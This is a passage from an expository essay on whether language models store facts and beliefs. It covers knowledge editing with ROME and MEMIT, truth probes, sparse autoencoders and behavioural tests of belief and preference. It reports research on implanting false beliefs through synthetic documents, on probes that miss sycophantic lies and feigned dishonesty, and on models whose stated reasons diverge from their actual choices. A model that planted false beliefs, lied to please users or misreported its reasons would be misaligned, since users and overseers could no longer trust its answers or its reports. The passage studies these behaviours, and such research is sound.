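They repeat the last run for every token and layer. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

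Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring late hidden states at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the prediction comes from there. Restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle") also helped. Restoring just the state at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks seemed to account for most of this effect, since restoring their contribution to that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

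Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of a name, its middle feed-forward blocks add what it has learned about the thing named. Attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Causal tracing changes activations, so by itself it shows only what happens during one answer. To test whether the weights of a middle block held the association, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite it there. They treated one of the block's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*. The key was the block's typical internal activity at the end of "Space Needle". They then searched for a value *v* that would make the model say "Paris" while leaving its general description of the Space Needle alone. Their method, ROME, computes new weights

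$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k},$$

where *C* records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying *W'* by *k* gives exactly *v*. For any other key *j*, the output changes in proportion to *k*<sup>⊤</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*j*, a measure of how much the two keys overlap once common patterns count for less. ROME is a large-scale relative of the corrected edit to the four-weight memory. It alters nearly all of the roughly ten million numbers in the matrix, but in one coordinated pattern.

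ROME worked well on the tests that Meng and colleagues devised. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96% of rephrased ones. It still gave the right answer the higher probability for 75% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78% before the edit. *Fine-tuning*, which is ordinary further training on the new fact, lowered that figure to 40%. When the researchers edited the model to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it also credited him with the first vaccine, but it did not start describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

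However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle did not change its answer for the famous landmark in Seattle, which required a separate edit. The multiplication table with separate rows for 12 × 13 and 13 × 12 has the same limitation. This doesn't rule out a belief, since a person can also recall a country's capital more readily than the country a capital belongs to. But it suggests that ROME changes a link from a name to an attribute rather than a proposition that the model can use in either direction.

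### Where researchers can change a fact

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Tracing often located facts in layers outside the range that editing methods normally changed, yet the edits still succeeded. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated.

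The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success, and different tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never added more than about three percentage points, which suggests that the small gain wasn't just due to ROME succeeding so often that there was little variation left to explain.

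Tracing and editing agreed earlier because, on average, middle layers are good places to edit and also show the largest tracing effects. For a particular fact, though, the tracing result is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the same hidden state, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute.

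This makes a successful edit weaker evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. A ROME edit may override the old association, wherever that is, like the exception that an engineer could add to the multiplying circuit. Tracing still shows which hidden states carry information about the Space Needle while the model answers, but it doesn't show that the weights at the same layer contain the fact.

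### What ought to change along with it

In Dennett's thought experiment, a surgeon tries to give Tom the belief that he has a brother in Cleveland, but Tom cannot name the brother. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model's answers should then also reflect that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, that the founder of Paisley Park Records has this sibling, and that Carminowe's profession is among those of Prince's siblings. The answers should be the same when Prince is called "Prince Roger Nelson", and they should still include Tyka Nelson as a sibling and give the same mother for Prince as before.

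Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Methods that changed the weights still averaged only between 38% and 66% on these tests. They did well when the question used another name for the subject, but much worse when it required an inference. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL got 27% of the logical consequences right.

Writing "Imagine that" and the new fact at the start of the prompt worked better than editing the weights, by 29 points on average for the model LLaMA. So these models could often draw the right inferences from a fact in the prompt, but had trouble using one that an editing method had put into the weights.

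### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Some of the early success came from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that testers commonly gave the model the correct beginning of an answer and checked whether it could continue. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the model received "Horacio" even if it would have started with another name. Testers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later mistakes.

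When Yang and colleagues let the model write its own answers, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of its errors, compared with reported success rates of about 96%. Individual methods ranged from 1% to 61%, with ROME at 59%. After 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to around 10%. If each edit replaced one separate entry, 1,000 edits should not lower success this much.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models on negated sentences. One edit changed the answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. An edited model should not then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". But after edits with MEMIT, a successor of ROME, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98% of ordinary prompts in one dataset and to 69% of negated ones. When the edits themselves used negated sentences, the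 model still completed 82% of ordinary prompts with the answer that the edits were meant to exclude.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to a word, largely regardless of the words between them. Their results are less uniform than they suggest, since the rate for negated prompts was only 4–8% in another dataset. They also made 2,000 edits to each model, which may itself have caused damage. But another test supports their conclusion. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen2.5 produced the new answer 93% of the time in one dataset, but it was right only 37% of the time when asked to judge whether sentences containing that answer were true or false. Someone who believed that Darrieux grew up speaking English would have no trouble judging such sentences about her.

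Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, explains one such failure and largely repairs it. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but when it must name her country's head of state without writing out any steps, it often names the head of state of her old country. On 213 questions of this kind, fine-tuned models were right about 30% of the time. The same models correctly combined two facts from their original training a little over half the time.

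Shi found that the model computes the second step from its hidden state at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of", starting in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had changed the model's final answer, but in those layers the hidden state was still closer to the old country than to the new one. Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model produces for the text "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, although the intervention supplied no information about Japan's head of state.

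Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, therefore teaches the model the new fact and also moves its hidden state at that phrase closer to its hidden state for "Japan". With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the two-step questions, compared with 54% for facts it had learned in the ordinary way. Two-step reasoning was thus less of an obstacle than Cohen and colleagues' results had suggested. The old fact had survived in a form that the model still used for inference, even though it stated the new one.

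Editing one fact with LEGIBLE also disrupts related facts, though. Of the facts of the same kind about other subjects that Qwen2.5 got right before an edit, it got only 66% right afterwards. That is better than the 42% after plain fine-tuning, but it falls short of Henry's case, since he forgets where his keys are and nothing else.

### A direction for truth

Researchers who run editing experiments look for one fact at a time. Others have looked for a property shared by all the sentences a model treats as true. If Fodor's belief box has a counterpart in a language model, it might be such a property, marking a sentence as true whatever its subject.

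In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to separate true from false sentences by a language model's hidden states. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a *direction* in the hidden states is enough to tell them apart. One way to find it is to subtract the average hidden state for many false sentences from the average for many true ones. A new sentence's score depends on how far its hidden state lies along that direction. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Marks and Tegmark chose hidden states that interventions had shown to influence the model, and found that their directions worked across topics and sentence structures.

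Both methods need someone to label the training sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do without labels by using pairs of opposite answers, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". They first remove the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two versions scores *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> between 0 and 1, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

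$$\left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^{+}, p^{-})\right]^2.$$

The first part is small when the scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second keeps the probe from scoring every answer 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, whereas two scores of 0.5 give 0.25 and two scores of 0.9 give 1.45.

The formula is appealing because it doesn't refer to truth, but this is also its weakness. It doesn't determine which end of the line means "true". Any other property that always belongs to exactly one of two opposite answers, such as being what most people would say, would also satisfy it.

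### Where truth probes fail

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the sentences they had been trained on. Poulis and colleagues show how such a failure can arise. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 rated almost all the true ones as false and almost all the false ones as true.

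A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. Paris and Australia don't belong together, so it would give the sentence a low score despite the "not". By the middle layers, a probe trained on the simple sentences also worked on negated ones. Researchers who test only one early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model has no general truth direction.

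Probing later still has limits. Poulis and colleagues also tested sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Probes could detect the truth of these sentences only much later, and probes trained on simple facts worked poorly on them. The model apparently has to work out whether such a sentence is true before a probe can detect anything, so it would be odd to say that the model had stored a belief about each one.

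In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. The probes also failed when the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

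A probe trained on all these cases at once did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues also removed the most general directions from the activations and found others that each worked for only one kind of truth. Pushing activations along these narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may be a by-product that the model doesn't use when it answers, like the numbers left in the multiplying circuit's input register.

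A probe trained on facts about the world also tends to rate "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read beliefs. These probes seem to detect whether a sentence is correct in the setting it refers to. In the proposed experiment about the town of Varn, they would probably be unable to tell the believers from the volunteers who learned the same sentences as fiction.

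### Facts learned from thousands of documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted facts in a way that resembles ordinary learning. In this method, which they call *synthetic document fine-tuning*, another model first writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. One of their 24 claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

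They judged the depth of a belief by three standards. They also compared the documents with two quicker methods: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, and AlphaEdit, a recent method derived from ROME.

To test the first standard, *generality*, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature, but someone who believed it should answer them differently. To test *robustness*, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used truth probes to see whether the claim *resembled real knowledge* inside the model.

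| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Ordinary truth probe rates it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Usually | Often gives it up | Usually |
| AlphaEdit | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The results also depended on the claim. Models readily accepted that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join a group of countries, an event too recent for their training data to contradict. They resisted the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. One model that had learned this false law from documents used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would call this in-between believing, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would suspect two conflicting stored beliefs.

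The prompted models show why it is risky to rely on truth probes: their activations looked much like those for real knowledge, yet they often abandoned the claim in an argument. The instruction put the claim into the activations but did not change the weights, so the model could suppose the claim was true while keeping everything that contradicted it. This also explains why prompting did so well on Cohen and colleagues' tests of inference but so badly here. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents to accept whatever facts their prompt listed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but under pressure the models still abandoned these beliefs more easily than ones implanted by documents about a single fact.

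Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test of whether implanted falsehoods resemble true facts inside a model. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained new probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the model's original training and three of five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't establish that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have responded to the style of the documents.

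Each set of documents described a whole world in which the claim was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. The model may therefore have applied the claims broadly partly because it had read about their consequences and didn't have to infer them, though it also applied the claims in programming tasks quite unlike the documents. Slocum and colleagues succeeded where Dennett's surgeon failed, but they did it by supplying many related claims along with the new one.

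### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers train them to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that looks for recurring patterns in a model's activations without being told what they are. It learns a long list of directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, usually many more than there are numbers in a hidden state, and rebuilds each hidden state *h* from a few of them:

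$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n,$$

where *b* is a constant and nearly all of the amounts *f* are zero for any one token. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers then read the passages in which a direction is most active and give it a name, such as "hypothetical scenarios".

Slocum and colleagues used one to find out what their harder probe was detecting. The probe relied on features for truth and falsehood, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may have helped the probe identify the false claims.

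Such features are useful for checking a probe, but they usually represent something closer to a topic or tone than a whole proposition. They also come from activations, so a feature that becomes active when the model reads about cakes doesn't show how the weights hold the baking temperature between questions.

### Stored items, directions or lookups

Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought it made no sense to ask what one proposition contributed to an answer from a network that spreads everything over the same weights. Work on language models has shown that the question makes sense and that experiments can partly answer it. A single pattern of changes across millions of weights can make a model describe Pierre Curie as a doctor while it still describes Millikan as a physicist. Shared weights can therefore hold associations that researchers can change more or less separately, with each association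 corresponding to a direction in the weights rather than a separate location.

These results still fall some way short of propositional modularity. Even the best edits damage related facts, and making many edits together does much more harm. None of these experiments has identified what training originally added for one fact and subtracted exactly that, as one can with the four-weight memory. They wrote new associations over old ones, which shows what the weights can hold but not how they held the original fact.

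In one respect, the model does produce its answer anew on each query. When a prompt mentions the Space Needle, the feed-forward blocks generate information about it, and the activations do not persist after the run. Chater could fairly call that improvisation. But the model relies on weights that existed before the query. Because of those weights it will say "Seattle" again next week, and someone who changes them can make it say "Paris".

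The evidence best fits the view that a model stores lasting associations as directions spread across shared weights and retrieves them anew for each question. The associations that researchers have edited most precisely are narrower than most beliefs, because they link a name to an attribute and may have the same effect even when a sentence contains "not". The implanted facts that behave most like beliefs are those a model learned from thousands of documents, but nobody has yet shown which changes in the weights produce them.

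## 2023 to 2026: tests for whether a language model has beliefs

A model that answers "Seattle" whenever someone asks where the Space Needle is has retained something from its training. Whether it believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle depends on what counts as a belief. Philosophers and computer scientists have tested for beliefs in two ways. Some look inside the model for a state that functions as a belief, while others check only whether attributing beliefs to the model helps predict its answers.

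### Four conditions on an inner belief

To find out whether a person thinks P is likelier than Q, an economist can offer her a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which offer she takes. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect all of its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking there. They want an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. A candidate has to meet four conditions, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

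- *Accuracy*: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "P and Q".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the tag to produce its output, as a believer relies on a belief.

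Researchers can check whether a probe's scores are coherent with arithmetic. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.85 to "Proust was a French author", the laws of probability require a score between 0.75 and 0.85 for the two sentences joined by "and", and a score of 0.1 for "Paris is not in France".

To check whether a model uses an internal representation of truth, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the model's output changes. For example, a model that represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true will recommend an umbrella to somebody going out in the rain. If researchers push its activation for that sentence towards falsehood, the model should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper.

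Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes met the accuracy condition on simple sentences but failed the coherence condition. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. Training a probe for coherence alone, as Burns and colleagues did, doesn't work either, because properties other than truth are also coherent. Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction that is accurate across many subjects, but it may fail the use condition because pushing activations along it didn't improve the model's answers.

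In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested a range of models against all four conditions. In the large models, probes separated true from false sentences well, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that held across topics. The main shortcoming was coherence, which was only moderate. Overall, the results are fairly good evidence that large models have something belief-like inside them.

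A model that failed the test could still have beliefs, because two of the conditions, uniformity and accuracy, partly reflect what investigators need. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity to make a representation useful to people. A model that marked truth differently for each subject would still track the truth, but investigators would not know where to look. The accuracy condition would also rule out a model that someone had deliberately trained on falsehoods.

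The conditions also don't require a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time for later work, noting that a standard model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A tag that met all four conditions while the model read a sentence would be an occurrent belief, but it would leave open what the weights store between conversations.

### Representations, but perhaps no agent

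Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, instead ask first whether models represent the world, and then whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think models do represent the world on every leading theory of representation, whether the theory requires inner states to carry information, have effects, support reasoning, mirror the structure of things, or result from a process of selection.

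The main example is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. Later work found that it relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb, which it uses alongside its record of the board.

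Another line of research uses "belief" in a technical sense. The setup is a machine that switches between hidden settings and prints symbols whose odds depend on the setting. An observer's *belief state* is the set of probabilities she should assign to the settings, given the symbols so far. Two belief states can agree about the next symbol but differ about later ones, so a system could predict the next symbol without distinguishing them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode belief states from ordinary language models after they have read at least 15,000 tokens of a machine's output. The researchers compared the probes with controls that had only the model's guess about the next symbol, to check that the probes weren't just picking up that guess.

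The experiment shows a model tracking something it can't observe. But the model builds the belief state while it reads, and its weights could not have contained the setting of a machine it had never encountered.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents, which are language models with tools such as file systems and web browsers, break a task into steps, write down a plan, test the result and try again when it fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job, but the user supplies the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Slightly rewording a request can also make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

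They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might be a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem doesn't care about chess. The second is that a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers, in which case some of the inconsistency would be lying. The second reply needs its own test, because almost any answer will please some imaginable user. It becomes a real hypothesis only if someone can use what a particular user wants to hear to predict how the model's answer will change.

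### Whether to study behaviour first

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the inner approach to make faster progress because researchers have complete access to a model's activations but limited evidence about its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this gets the order wrong. Their main argument relies on the difference between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A builder preparing a quote may accept that every delivery will be late, because underestimating delays would be expensive, even though she would not bet on it. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with her other assumptions, so a state like it could pass many of the tests for belief.

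Philosophers distinguish beliefs from assumptions by changing the circumstances. If a builder makes an assumption about deliveries because she has to pay for delays, she will drop it when she no longer has to pay, even if she has learned nothing new about deliveries. Her beliefs should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained to sort true from false sentences is too coarse to detect this difference.

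Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied an ostrich feather by itself would never guess that birds fly. They would have to see flight before they could ask what feathers contribute to it. Similarly, researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt, and testing those signals revealed a filtering mechanism. For a language model, the counterpart of a habitat is a conversation. Friedman and Duede would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier exchange the model can see.

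The experiments on implanted facts partly support them. Slocum and colleagues found how loosely models held a false claim from the prompt by arguing against it, not with a truth probe. But Shi had to examine activations to explain why edited models stated a new fact yet kept reasoning from the old one. Researchers can also run a probe while they vary the stakes, so the argument from acceptance is a reason to combine probes with behavioral tests.

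### Sceptics

Some critics think a language model has no mind, so neither method could find a belief in one. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls this the "mindless machines" view and quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who describes a language model as a statistical algorithm that "does not think or consider". These critics usually argue that a model only predicts the next word, and that this explains everything it does without mentioning beliefs.

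As it stands, the argument is weak. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth because doing so helped them leave descendants. Shevlin adds that describing a system's arithmetic doesn't make other accounts of the system redundant. A chess program's moves all follow from arithmetic too, but its opponent still benefits from asking what it is trying to capture.

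Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models trained only on text lack the intentions needed to give their sentences a meaning. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that only the speaker's intention settles which. If Sita mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says the sentence, what she says is false, even though everyone around her can see the cricket bat in the window and thinks she means that. In their view, models trained only on text lack such intentions and other relevant attitudes because they have no information about the things that words refer to. Their conclusion is about meaning, but a system without any such attitudes could hardly have beliefs about those things either.

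Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's contact with things can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations. Similarly, a barometer reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other. Many newer models also process images.

That seems enough to answer the claim that text contains no information about the world. The point about intention remains, but an experiment could at least clarify it. Suppose a model's activations at the word "bat" differed depending on whether it was about to write about caves or cricket, and swapping those activations changed the subject. Then something inside the model would determine which kind of bat the sentence was about, and a sceptic would have to explain what an intention adds to that.

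### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists can ignore a system's internal states and ask only how well its behaviour fits that of a rational believer. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that attributing beliefs and desires is useful only if some standard of rationality limits which ones we may attribute, because strange enough beliefs and desires could make sense of any behaviour.

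Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had an unknown with two possible answers:

- From a patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- From the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players hide their roles, is a particular player a werewolf?
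- From the description of a social-science experiment, did people in condition A score higher on average than people in condition B?

They asked sixteen questions about every case. Three asked for a likelihood, given as a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to act, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against the player. Four gave a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Four offered a bet, such as gaining 9 points if the patient is ill and losing 1 if not. The last four stated how many times worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

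Smolin and Wilder matched the last three groups so that a rational agent would treat them alike. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 10%. The threshold is also 10% if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. It represents how strongly the model believes that the patient is ill. For each yes-or-no question, the chance that the model says yes is

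$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Each question has its own *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every patient. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −*a*/*b*, so this ratio is its threshold, and *b* determines how sharply its answers change around it. Smolin and Wilder required *b* to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without such limits the test would be uninformative, because one number can encode any sixteen answers if the decoding rule is complicated enough.

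Suppose *a* = 6.6 and *b* = 3 (invented values) for the question with the 10% threshold. A model has put a new patient's risk at 0.2, called disease "somewhat unlikely" and chosen the range from 13% to 30%, which suggests that *z* is about 0.2. Since logit(0.2) is −1.39, the sum is 6.6 − 3 × 1.39 = 2.43, which converts to a 92% chance that the model will recommend screening. (The actual method averages over all the values of *z* that fit the answers.) A model with the same threshold but much noisier decisions might have *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0.5.

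| | Chance of "screen" if *z* = 0.2 | Chance of "screen" if *z* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp decisions (*b* = 3) | 92% | 10% |
| Noisy decisions (*b* = 0.5) | 60% | 41% |

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. They predicted the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which is how often a prediction correctly ranks two patients whom the model treated differently. Guessing scores 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weak ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, made no detectable difference.

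The predictions also carried over to new situations. For example, Smolin and Wilder fitted one equation for thresholds and bets and used it to predict decisions about missed cases and false alarms. They also fitted it on two domains and tested it on the third, and then changed framing and domain together. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for weaker ones, which often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Even so, a weak model's answers within each framing tended to rise with *z*. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but convert them into decisions inconsistently.

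Capability here means a score on a general index of performance. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (2026) found that increasing model size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures.

### Why prediction doesn't show storage

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they tested only single decisions about unknowns with two possible answers, which is a small part of what people use language models for. They take no position on whether belief requires a particular kind of inner state, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their measurements and still refuse to call *z* a belief. Whatever produces *z* may also work quite differently from anything in a human being.

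For an interpretationist, this is still a strong result. The hypothesis that a model has a degree of belief and acts on it sensibly was simple and could have failed, and it largely did fail for weak models. Success in an unfamiliar domain is especially hard to explain by habits specific to kidney patients.

It doesn't follow that *z* is stored anywhere. Every question came with the whole patient profile and an instruction to reason before answering. The model could have worked out the risk afresh sixteen times and reached much the same figure each time, just as the multiplying circuit gives 156 whenever someone enters 12 and 13. It needed to keep only the ability to work out the risk from one question to the next. Even during a single answer, the model might never compute one overall figure, if several processes that respond to age and medical history happen to agree.

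Researchers could look for *z* now that they know how it should behave. They could train a probe to predict it from the activations, shift the activations as if *z* had risen from 0.05 to 0.2, and check whether decisions changed in all three framings by the amounts in the equation. If a single shift produced all these changes, a representationalist would have good evidence of a belief in current use. Smolin and Wilder recommend their method for specifying what others should look for inside the model.

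### Desires and utility functions

The counterpart of *z* for desires is a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a system prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether one consistent utility function could account for a model's choices across many scenarios. Such a function fitted the choices of more capable models better, and the researchers concluded that models develop value systems that nobody programmed.

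Other studies make these preferences look less settled. Smolin and Wilder cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models made contradictory decisions when a problem was framed differently. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) cite a study by Rozen and others in which a model's values looked consistent or inconsistent depending on how the researchers elicited them. They also cite a study by Gu and others in which the preferences models stated differed substantially from those their choices revealed.

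Both sets of findings can be right. The students who chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other might have been consistent in their choices and consistent in their prices, but used a different scale of values for each task. If a utility function fits a model's answers to one kind of question, those answers are consistent with each other. To show that the model has a preference, the function must also predict its answers when someone asks in another way. Smolin and Wilder applied this test to belief.

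Their equation is also relevant to desire. A model that recommends screening whenever *z* exceeds 10% behaves as if missing a case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. But most of the questions supplied that ratio in the prompt, so the model's threshold shows how well it follows instructions. Only the question that left the threshold open could reveal the model's own priorities.

Freedman and Toni studied priorities that nobody had specified. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They used a model's choices on 400 problems per theme to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. Suppose the estimated weights are 1.2 per step of efficacy and 1.0 per step of safety. If drug A is one step better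 on efficacy and two steps worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal, drug A scores 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 relative to drug B. The model will then probably choose drug B, because the difference in safety outweighs the difference in efficacy.

The predictions matched 80% of the models' choices. But the attribute that the models said had mattered most matched the one implied by the estimated weights only 61% of the time. The figure ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies. The models' reports weren't random, since they almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border. Some of the mismatches may also come from errors in the estimated weights. Still, the models resemble the shoppers who chose stockings by position and praised the fabric. Their choices followed a fairly regular tendency, but asking them about it was an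 unreliable way to discover it.

### Whose belief it is

A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and may give different answers in each. In a game of Werewolf, it might rate a player as a likely werewolf in one conversation and as probably innocent in another. A belief about that player might belong to the *base model* (the weights that all conversations share) or to an *instance* (those weights together with the text of one conversation).

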